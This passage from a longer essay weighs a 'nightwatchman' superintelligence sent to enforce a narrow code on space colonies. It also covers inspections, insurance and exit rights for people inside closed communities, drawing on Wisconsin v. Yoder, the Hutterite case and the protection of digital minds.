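One defence would be to treat warnings and prohibitions differently. A nightwatchman could act on a warning about a new weapon after checking the physics itself, because the physics would be hard for a dictator to fake. A new prohibition could require the colony's consent or the agreement of many widely separated settlements. That would make the code harder to abuse, but also harder to correct if it omitted something important.

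*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* addresses an easier version of this problem on Earth, where messages arrive at once. It proposes letting a consensus of the major powers amend the enforcer's duties or retire it. It advises against naming the United States or China in the conditions, because they may no longer matter in a hundred years. The same reasoning applies to Earth, which might hold a negligible share of humanity long before the nightwatchmen switch off.

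Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) recommends that major new laws and institutions should expire unless people renew them. Its example is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members began with interim agreements, which helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. The definitive agreements took effect nine years later.

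An expiry date would be risky for a nightwatchman. If the nightwatchman shut down whenever a renewal failed to arrive, colonists could escape it by jamming the signal, and a war on Earth could switch off enforcement everywhere. If it carried on without a renewal, the date would have no effect. The authority could instead set an expiry date for the requirement that new ships carry an enforcer, but this would not free the colonies that already had one.

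### Rules that are too broad or too narrow

A broad code could permanently prevent moral and social progress. If a government in 1700 had sent out enforcers that nobody could overcome, they might still be enforcing slave owners' property rights. People who hid fugitive slaves broke the law, and their disobedience helped change it. Perfect enforcement would make such disobedience impossible. But if the code is too narrow, somebody will find a harmful act it does not cover.

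Even Forethought's short list contains one disputed rule, the protection of property. A nightwatchman that enforces it would preserve whatever division of space exists when the ships leave. According to *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality*, that division would matter far more than who owns the biggest house, because energy will ultimately determine how long people can live. Somebody with a thousand galaxies could live roughly a thousand times as long as somebody with one. Later generations might reasonably want to share those years more equally, but the enforcer would treat doing so without the owners' consent as theft. A ban on starting wars over territory would prevent most of the violence without making every property claim permanent.

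Lists of duties also tend to grow as people write them. The 2025 proposal for Earth begins with keeping the peace, which includes stopping invasions and large biological attacks. It then adds blocking rival ASIs, early claims to space, permanent dictatorships and underhanded negotiating tactics such as extortion. One reader objected that most negotiation is underhanded in some sense and that countries would never accept such a rule. Others asked what the enforcer would do if China sent police to Taiwan, or if a persecuted minority tried to secede from a state that was killing its members. According to the proposal, major powers might demand exceptions before they agree.

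Forethought would not trust any present government with this much power, and its support for the plan depends on strong guarantees that the nightwatchman would enforce only the narrow code. This is the right condition, but very hard to meet. The guarantee has to convince the colonists as well as the authority, since the colonists would have no remedy if it proved false. They should be able to have experts they choose examine the design before departure. After landing, any switch that let them shut down an abusive nightwatchman would also let them shut down one doing its job.

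### Whether this is still exit

The liberal reply is that colonists with a nightwatchman could still live in almost any way they liked. They could abolish money, found a monastery, crown a queen or live without electricity. No existing state imposes so few demands on its citizens. The nightwatchman might also make them freer by protecting a small colony from a stronger neighbour. Forethought points out that other ways to make space safe, such as having a very wise AI make all the important decisions in each star system, would leave much less room for choice. It thinks its own plan may involve close to the minimum lock-in needed to prevent catastrophe.

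The objection is that nobody could ever leave the nightwatchman. Forethought quotes the investor Peter Thiel, who wrote that space offers "a limitless possibility for escape from world politics". Under this plan, colonists could escape politicians, but the strongest power in their world would travel with them. Forethought concedes that the plan may conflict with some ideas of freedom, self-determination and privacy, and that the nightwatchman might have to monitor every large industrial facility in a star system.

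Watching individuals as well would be affordable. In 2022, according to Finnveden and colleagues, it cost about $10 an hour to rent computers that could perform roughly as many operations as a human brain. At that price, one watcher for each of the 5,000 colonists would have cost about $440 million a year. If computing prices fell sixfold per decade, the slowest rate they cite, the cost after twenty years would be about $12 million a year, or $2,400 per person. Cost would not deter the authority from watching every colonist, so the code would have to limit this surveillance.

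Goldstein and Salib give a more general reason for caution about such plans. They liken people who now want to replace liberal institutions to Marx, who correctly saw dangers in industrial capitalism but wrongly concluded that only a radical transition could avert them. In their view, elections, property rights and free contracts steered the early industrial countries away from the worst outcomes. Colonies might similarly find ways to manage their dangers that nobody can now predict. But industrial countries could observe low wages and polluted rivers and then pass laws against them, whereas nobody could learn from a weapon that destroyed the galaxy on its first use. The comparison is therefore a good argument against giving the nightwatchman wide powers over colonial life, but a weak one against forbidding that weapon.

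A reader of the 2025 proposal suggested a compromise in which several nightwatchmen govern separate territories and people move freely between them. The 5,000 could then leave an enforcer that treated them badly, which would restore some of the pressure that exit puts on rulers. The reader accepted that some nightwatchmen would be lax about AI and departures into space, and saw this as a protection against global tyranny. That seems right for ordinary rules, but if a danger threatened the whole galaxy, everyone's safety would depend on the laxest territory.

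Leaving with a nightwatchman is still exit for most people who want to leave, because they mainly want to live under their own laws. The minimum rules would still bind them, since no design for a safe world could exempt everyone. But moving from occasional enforcement by a distant government to constant enforcement by an ASI is a real loss, even if the rules stay the same.

The 5,000 would feel that loss more than most, since they left home to get away from AI. They might prefer instead to travel slowly, take no self-replicating machines and agree never to build any. By Forethought's reasoning, such a ship would not need a nightwatchman. But their descendants could break the promise, so the authority would want to send an enforcer before they became able to build such machines.

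### The same bargain on Earth

An authority could also let people leave for the floating city on the condition that they admit inspectors, give up certain equipment or pay for any harm they cause. A ship can reach the city in a week, so the authority can keep its enforcers at home and would not have to send an ASI with the residents.

Inspections would have to be frequent enough to leave time for a response. In the earlier example, the makers of the forbidden weapon leave detectable signs after 18 months and finish after two years. If inspectors visited every four months, they would find those signs by month 22 at the latest. They would need another month to identify the makers and a week to send a ship, which would leave about three weeks before the weapon was finished.

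The IAEA's nuclear inspections already work in a similar way, as does the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets inspectors into chemical plants while allowing the host to protect unrelated secrets. Any member can also demand an inspection of a suspicious site at short notice, but none did so in the convention's first 25 years. An authority that needed another government's request before searching the floating city might therefore wait too long.

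AI could make inspections less intrusive. A human inspector looking for a virus may find a love letter or an illegal newspaper and cannot forget it. In the comments on *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, a reader suggests using AI inspectors and erasing their memories after each search, keeping only a report on the forbidden weapon. Another reader replies that people should distrust any promise to search only for weapons, because governments will be tempted to use the same access for other purposes. The city could partly protect itself by examining the inspector's software beforehand and limiting the inspector's report to whether it found a breach and where.

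Limits on equipment would suit a community that wanted few visitors. The 5,000 could agree to own no machines for making DNA and no advanced AI chips, and to buy medicines and computing services from monitored suppliers. Governments already restrict exports of equipment that can help make weapons. Customs officers can enforce such limits without AI as long as the equipment is large, rare and hard to make. Once a city's own workshops can produce it, the authority has to rely on inspections again.

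Liability would leave residents free to decide how to avoid harm, but make them pay if they failed. States accept a version of this in space. In 1978 a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada, and the Soviet Union later paid three million Canadian dollars. The floating city could not pay for a pandemic, so the authority might require insurance. If a pandemic would cost $10 trillion, then

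fair annual premium = $10 trillion × chance per year that the city causes one

At a hazard rate of one in a million, this comes to $10 million a year, or $2,000 per resident. At one in a thousand, it is $2 million per resident, which would probably end the research or the city. No private insurer could pay $10 trillion, and nobody knows the true hazard rate, so governments would have to back the policy and would want to inspect the laboratories first.

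| Condition on leaving | Existing parallel | Does it need AI? | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Nuclear and chemical weapons treaties | No, though AI could protect privacy | Weapons become small, cheap or quick to make |
| Limits on equipment | Export controls | No | Residents can make the equipment themselves |
| Liability and insurance | Compensation for damage from satellites | No | The harm exceeds what anyone can pay, or the culprits do not care |
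| Nightwatchman | None | Yes, an aligned ASI | The ASI is flawed, or someone captures its updates |

The authority could keep inspectors on Mars at all times and replace them every 26 months. Humans might be able to do this job, since they could expect to go home and would have less time to become colonists themselves. They would need some way to stop a breach without waiting for help, such as control over the colony's most dangerous machines. If the colony were ten light years away, no replacements could reach them within a normal career.

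## Harm to people inside communities that have left

Inspections, insurance and equipment limits protect outsiders. Suppose the floating city meets all these conditions and never endangers anyone else, but after thirty years its elders take girls out of school at ten, keep all wages in a common fund and read every outgoing message. Of the four minimum rules, only the bans on slavery and torture protect residents from their own community, and neither clearly forbids these practices. If the authority also enforces an exit right, a resident who hates this life is allowed to leave, but that may not help her much.

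### What a right to leave is worth without money or schooling

The legal philosopher Leslie Green calls people in her position "internal minorities", meaning those with little power inside a group that is itself a minority. He argues that leaving a religion or culture is risky and painful. A member's ability to leave therefore doesn't prove that she stayed willingly, or that she gave up her rights by staying.

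The political theorist Susan Moller Okin applied a similar argument to women in *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002). In many traditional communities, girls get less schooling than boys, marry young and learn early that women should obey, so the members with the most reason to leave are often the least able to. By Hirschman's reasoning, they will also have less influence if they stay, because nobody has to worry about losing them.

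A lack of money can make leaving as hard as a lack of schooling can. In 1970 the Supreme Court of Canada decided a case brought by two Hutterites whose colony had expelled them. Hutterites own everything in common, so the men left with nothing and asked for a share of the colony's assets. The court refused, out of respect for the group's religious autonomy. One judge dissented, arguing that a church may not make rules that in effect stop its members from changing their religion.

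Kukathas grants that groups mistreat their members but argues that an outside power strong enough to correct them is the greater danger. For example, Australian governments took Aboriginal children from their families for much of the twentieth century, and many officials believed they were helping. *Exit, freedom and gender* (Kukathas, 2013) also points out that the role of an exit right depends partly on the character of the group and on a person's status within it.

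A 2008 case from Texas supports both sides. Officials removed 439 children and young women from a polygamous sect's ranch after allegations of rape and forced under-age marriage. Some of the women said they did not want to be rescued. Within two months the state's highest court found that officials had not justified taking all the children, and most went home. The removal had harmed families who had no part in the abuse. But a jury later convicted the sect's leader of sexually assaulting two girls, partly on evidence from the ranch.

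Outsiders can also misjudge what they see. Parekh's *Varied Moral World* describes Muslim girls in France and the Netherlands who chose to wear headscarves, partly to reassure conservative parents and partly to show boys at school how they wished to be treated. Many French feminists saw only subordination. Parekh thinks it would be "impractical, dangerous, and counterproductive" to deny minorities group rights until they had reformed themselves, partly because inequality between men and women is hard to measure beyond a certain point. This is a good objection to a general test of whether a community treats women fairly, but it has less force against a short list of specific acts, such as locking someone up.

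The choice between leaving a group alone and reforming it may also be too narrow. Zucker (2022), in *Between Intra-Group Vulnerability and Inter-Group Vulnerability*, argues that scholars have overlooked the state's part in making members vulnerable. For example, a country that deports a migrant woman if she leaves her husband may do more to trap her than any custom of her community. The central authority would make the same mistake if it let the floating city go but gave its residents nowhere to return to, and it could correct this without telling the elders how to live.

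### Amish schooling and the children's own wishes

This problem is hardest in the case of children, because they did not choose the community and their parents decide how much they learn about alternatives. The best-known case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972). Wisconsin required children to attend school until they were 16. Three Amish fathers kept their children, aged 14 and 15, at home after the eighth grade because they believed high school would expose the children to worldly values and endanger their salvation. A county court fined each father $5.

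The Supreme Court ruled for the fathers. Chief Justice Burger, writing for the majority, accepted that compulsory high school might destroy the Amish community, and found that one or two more years of school would add little to the practical training Amish teenagers already received. Wisconsin argued that some of the children would leave the community and be unprepared for life outside. The majority called this "highly speculative", saw no specific evidence of how many left, and expected that employers would want hard-working people with farm skills.

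Justice White agreed with the result but thought the case was close. He noted that some Amish children might want to become nuclear physicists or ballet dancers, and he thought the state had a legitimate interest in giving them that option. He would have seen the case very differently if the parents had refused all schooling.

Justice Douglas dissented in part, because nobody had asked two of the three children what they wanted. Frieda Yoder had testified that her own beliefs kept her out of school, so he accepted the ruling in her father's case. He wanted new hearings for the other two, Barbara Miller and Vernon Yutzy. A child who hoped to be a pianist or an astronaut would have to break with Amish tradition, he wrote, and students have a right to be "masters of their own destiny". He also cited a researcher who found that 30 percent of members had left one Pennsylvania church. Wisconsin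 had only 256 school-age Amish children in 1968, so asking them all would have been practical. If 30 percent of them later left, about 77 people would have done so with only an eighth-grade education.

The majority answered that the children were not parties to the case and that Wisconsin had prosecuted the parents without regard to what the children wanted. It left open what a court should do if an Amish child asked to attend high school against her parents' wishes.

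The hearing Douglas proposed is better than assuming that parents speak for their children, but it can't do much for a child who knows too little to want something different. A 15-year-old who has never met a physicist is unlikely to ask to become one. Children have to learn about the alternatives before they are asked, which is why Alexander's imaginary UniGov sends a teacher to every community. By most estimates at least 85 percent of Amish children now join the church as adults, but that may be because they like the life, because leaving is hard, or both.

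The floating city could not rely on this ruling. The majority said the exemption would not cover a way of life based on philosophical and personal choice, like Henry Thoreau's at Walden Pond. The 5,000 left because they disliked how much AI ran daily life, and they also lack the three centuries of peaceful history that impressed the court.

But a footnote in the majority opinion would help the city's residents. It says that a government's threat to the Amish faith still matters even if believers could move to a more tolerant state or country. By the same reasoning, a community should not be able to excuse mistreating its members by pointing out that they may leave.

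### People who never chose to enter

An Amish teenager who leaves can walk to the next town. Someone born on Mars may need almost three years to reach Earth, if she can pay for a place on the ship and her body can cope with Earth's stronger gravity. Leaving a colony ten light years away is much harder. Suppose a girl there sends a request for asylum to Earth when she is 16. The answer reaches her when she is 36. If she then leaves at half the speed of light, the trip takes twenty years by Earth's clocks and about seventeen by hers, so she arrives at 53 in a society that nobody she knows has seen.

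Leaving for Earth is hardly an option for her. A realistic exit right would require a second community on the same planet that was obliged to admit her. Before departure, the authority could require each expedition to establish at least two separately governed settlements, or it could reserve a neutral town, as Alexander does with his capital. That would work only while the settlements stayed independent and did not agree to return each other's runaways. It would also strain a small group, since 5,000 people would have to divide their doctors, engineers and machines between two places.

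After a century, probably nobody in the colony will have chosen to go there, unless medicine has greatly extended life. The first settlers' consent may justify the risks they took themselves, but not what they do to their grandchildren.

Digital minds (minds that run as software) would have an even weaker exit right if colonists created them. Whoever owned the computer could pause them, edit their memories or delete them, which could harm them if they were conscious, though it is uncertain whether they would be. They could travel more easily than humans, since a radio signal could carry them to another star at the speed of light, but the owner would have to send the signal and somebody at the other end would have to provide a computer. Sending a copy would also leave the original behind unless someone shut it down, which many minds might regard as death.

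A maker could also design a mind that never wanted to leave. Human parents influence their children's wishes, but the children often rebel. A mind whose maker had removed every rebellious thought would say it was content, perhaps truthfully. Nobody could tell from its answer whether the maker had treated it well.

### Why easy defence can make rescue harder

Colonists might create such minds in enormous numbers. This is one source of suffering risks, which are risks of suffering on a far larger scale than any that has existed. Forethought warns that a misguided or cruel civilisation could cause suffering many orders of magnitude worse than factory farming. A defence advantage, which protects neighbours from a dangerous colony, would also protect the colony from anyone who tried to help its victims. If a colony could hold off ten times its own strength, more than ten equally strong colonies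 would have to join forces to free its slaves.

In a comment on Jordan Stone's post about interstellar travel, Parrack said he had long opposed strong government in space for fear of tyranny but had come to favour it, partly for this reason. He asked readers to imagine the Atlantic slave trade lasting for millennia with hundreds of millions of times as many victims. If defenders have the advantage, people elsewhere might launch ships to end it and find they could do nothing. Stone agreed, and said humanity should not accept a mostly wonderful future in which a few star systems suffer.

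The argument also weakens Kukathas's case for dispersed power, even when a bad ruler harms only one colony. If one colony could hold more minds than all the others combined, its mistakes might cause more suffering than the centre's.

Even so, preventing suffering does not require the nearly perfect enforcement needed to stop a galaxy-ending weapon. Suppose 1,000 of a million colonies would commit a forbidden act, and enforcement stops 99 percent of them. Ten still commit it. Enforcement has saved the victims in 990 colonies if the act is torture, but it has saved nobody if the act destroys the galaxy. Forethought similarly suggests that different rules could have different levels of surveillance, with the strictest reserved for dangers such as vacuum decay. The main exception is a colony with far more victims than the rest, because missing it could undo most of the benefit.

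Neighbours could not rely on telescopes to find such harm. In discussing contracts between galaxies, Forethought notes that computers running blissful minds would probably look about the same from space as computers running copies of one particular man. Computers running minds in agony would presumably look the same. An enforcer would have to examine what the machines were doing, and one able to do that in every colony could abuse its access or become a tyrant. People who believe that suffering matters most therefore have a strong reason to fear a bad enforcer as well as a bad colony.

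### What counts as slavery and torture

The bans on slavery and torture in *AI 2040* seem like the least controversial rules possible, and existing law defines both terms. The Slavery Convention of 1926 defines slavery as the condition of a person over whom someone exercises any of the powers of ownership. The 1984 convention against torture defines torture as severe pain or suffering intentionally inflicted by a public official, or with an official's consent, for purposes such as punishment or getting a confession.

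Neither definition fits digital minds well. Companies routinely exercise powers of ownership over AI systems by buying, copying and deleting them. If the systems are persons, much of the economy runs on slavery, and if they are not, a colonist could lawfully own billions of them. The definition of torture would not cover a private owner who hurt digital minds for amusement without any official's involvement.

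Consent makes the rules harder to apply. A monk may promise lifelong obedience, and a runner may endure hours of pain to finish a race. Most people wouldn't call either of them a victim, because they chose this and can stop. But a digital mind whose maker designed it to love obedience also says that it chose. The supplement on space governance asks what counts as a negative experience, and whether a painful one might be acceptable if it were necessary for a very good life. Grief might qualify, since people could avoid it entirely only by not loving anyone.

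A reader objected that an ASI able to work out the exact limits of these bans could probably answer most other moral questions with a little more time. If so, the reader argued, governments should ask it what an ideal interstellar civilisation would look like before they negotiate a treaty to divide space. The reader also complained that the scenario made philosophical skill seem to come automatically with superintelligence.

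One of the scenario's authors largely agreed. He thinks people should mostly hand such problems to AIs at that point, and said the team described particular rules to show concretely what the answers might look like. He hopes many people will have years to work on making AIs good at philosophy, with help from AIs of roughly human ability, before anyone builds ASI.

That reply explains why the scenario contains specific rules, but governments would still need to decide whether to define torture before signing the treaty. If they sign first, colonies that profit from a narrow definition will resist a broader one. The treaty could reduce this problem by banning the clear cases immediately and forbidding colonies to create large numbers of digital minds until people had settled the unclear ones. That would delay some good lives, but the delay would be easier to undo than the creation of a trillion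 bad lives.

Another reader thought the bans were far from sufficient under any definition, because a colony could raise its children to believe anything without enslaving or torturing them. A defender of the scenario admitted that a rule against brainwashing would be harder to write, and suggested forbidding people to bind themselves permanently unless they had some idea of what they were giving up. This proposal resembles Douglas's concern for Amish children, though here adults would be making the commitment.

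### A dictator with a permanent share of space

A government can oppress people without enslaving or torturing them, and dividing space could make such a government permanent. One critic of *AI 2040* worries that the agreement between the United States and China would let each country run its share of the universe as it liked. A dictator might then have arbitrary power over as many as 10^52 future people. The critic thinks this would be wrong even if those people had lives worth living, but admits that rivalry between states makes an alternative hard to find.

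The effects of a hasty division can last for centuries. *Carving up the future* cites the agreement between Spain and Portugal to partition the Americas, made within 15 months of Columbus's return in March 1493. They had no maps of the land, only accounts of one voyage to the Caribbean, yet Brazilians still speak Portuguese because of that agreement. The people who already lived there had no part in the negotiations, and most of the future inhabitants of a dictator's galaxies could have no part in dividing them because they would not exist yet.

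The methods that might keep a nightwatchman in power for millions of years could do the same for a dictator. Forethought's *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* explains that human labour would soon be worth nothing, and that the whole economy and military could in principle obey one person. *Introducing Plan A* predicts that each country will either give its AIs its own values or leave that choice to companies and individuals, so a dictator could choose AIs that shared his aims. It also supposes people will probably have conquered ageing by 2100, so he might never die of old age. A guaranteed share of space would protect him from foreign enemies too.

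Defenders of the scenario answer that the likely alternative is an all-out struggle over whose values control the future. One of them compares the division to religious toleration, which ended long wars between people who each thought the other side's beliefs were terrible. Refusing any share to autocracies might also drive them out of the agreement that prevents a race to ASI. These are good reasons to offer such governments something, but weaker reasons to give a ruler unlimited power over everyone who will ever live in their territory.

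The authority could instead give shares to individual citizens, as the epilogue does, but a dictator could force his subjects to hand theirs over. It could require free elections in every share, though rulers who hold no elections at home would be unlikely to agree. Or it could guarantee that anyone may leave. A dictator might accept that more readily, expecting few to go, and the guarantee would limit his power over the people he started with. But he could replace them by creating digital subjects who never wished to leave, so the agreement would also have to limit what kinds of minds he could make.

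### Three standards for protecting residents

The authority has to choose how much to find out about life inside a community. It could stay out completely, guarantee each resident a way to leave, or search for specific abuses.

| Standard | What outsiders must observe | What privacy residents lose | Whom it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| No interference | Only dangers to other communities | None beyond existing safety inspections | Anyone whom the community holds or mistreats |
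| A guaranteed and funded way out | Who lives there, and whether each person has heard the offer and can accept it | Their names, and a regular private conversation | Young children, and people or minds shaped not to want to leave |
| Inspection for listed abuses | Homes, hospitals, places of detention and large computers | Much of their home life, and possibly their thoughts | Victims of anything not on the list |

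A no-interference standard keeps outsiders away, but residents may still have little privacy. In the floating city, the elders read everyone's messages whether or not the authority does. The standard suits communities whose members can already leave easily and have friends or relatives outside who would notice if they disappeared.

A funded way out requires an accurate list of residents, because a community could otherwise hide the people most likely to leave. An officer would meet each resident alone, explain the offer and ask whether they wanted to accept it. Everyone would attend, so the elders could not tell who had asked for the meeting. At half an hour each, meeting all 5,000 residents once a year would take 2,500 hours, or about a year and a half of one person's working time. The authority would have to pay for travel, housing and training, and keep the money where the community could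 not take it. Children would need enough schooling to understand the offer and, from some age, perhaps 14, a right to be heard separately from their parents.

Such an offer would have helped the expelled Hutterites and any Amish teenager who wanted to study physics. It would not be enough for a mother who stays because the elders would keep her children if she left, unless an outside court could decide who should raise them. The authority would also have to find people the community had left off the list, which might occasionally require a search.

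Inspecting for abuse can be less frequent than inspecting for a weapon, because stopping continuing abuse late still helps the victim. If inspectors visit a random share *p* of homes each month and always recognise abuse, then

average time before inspectors find the abuse = 1/*p* months

If inspectors visited 5 percent of homes each month, compared with the 23 percent of laboratories they had to visit in the earlier example, they would uncover abuse after 20 months on average. Twenty months is a long time for the victim, and inspectors would visit nearly half of all homes at least once a year. Complaints from people who had left would let inspectors search fewer homes and find abuse sooner, so a working exit right would reduce the need for this standard.

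Random visits would be too infrequent to protect digital minds. A mind that ran a thousand times faster than a human brain would experience more than 1,600 years in those 20 months. The authority would need to monitor large computers continuously, and inspectors might have to read a mind's thoughts to find out whether it was suffering. Sealed software that reported only signs of severe distress would expose less of a mind's thoughts, but nobody yet knows which signs to look for. The authority could also exempt computers too small to run many minds, which would keep household machines private but leave any minds on them unprotected.
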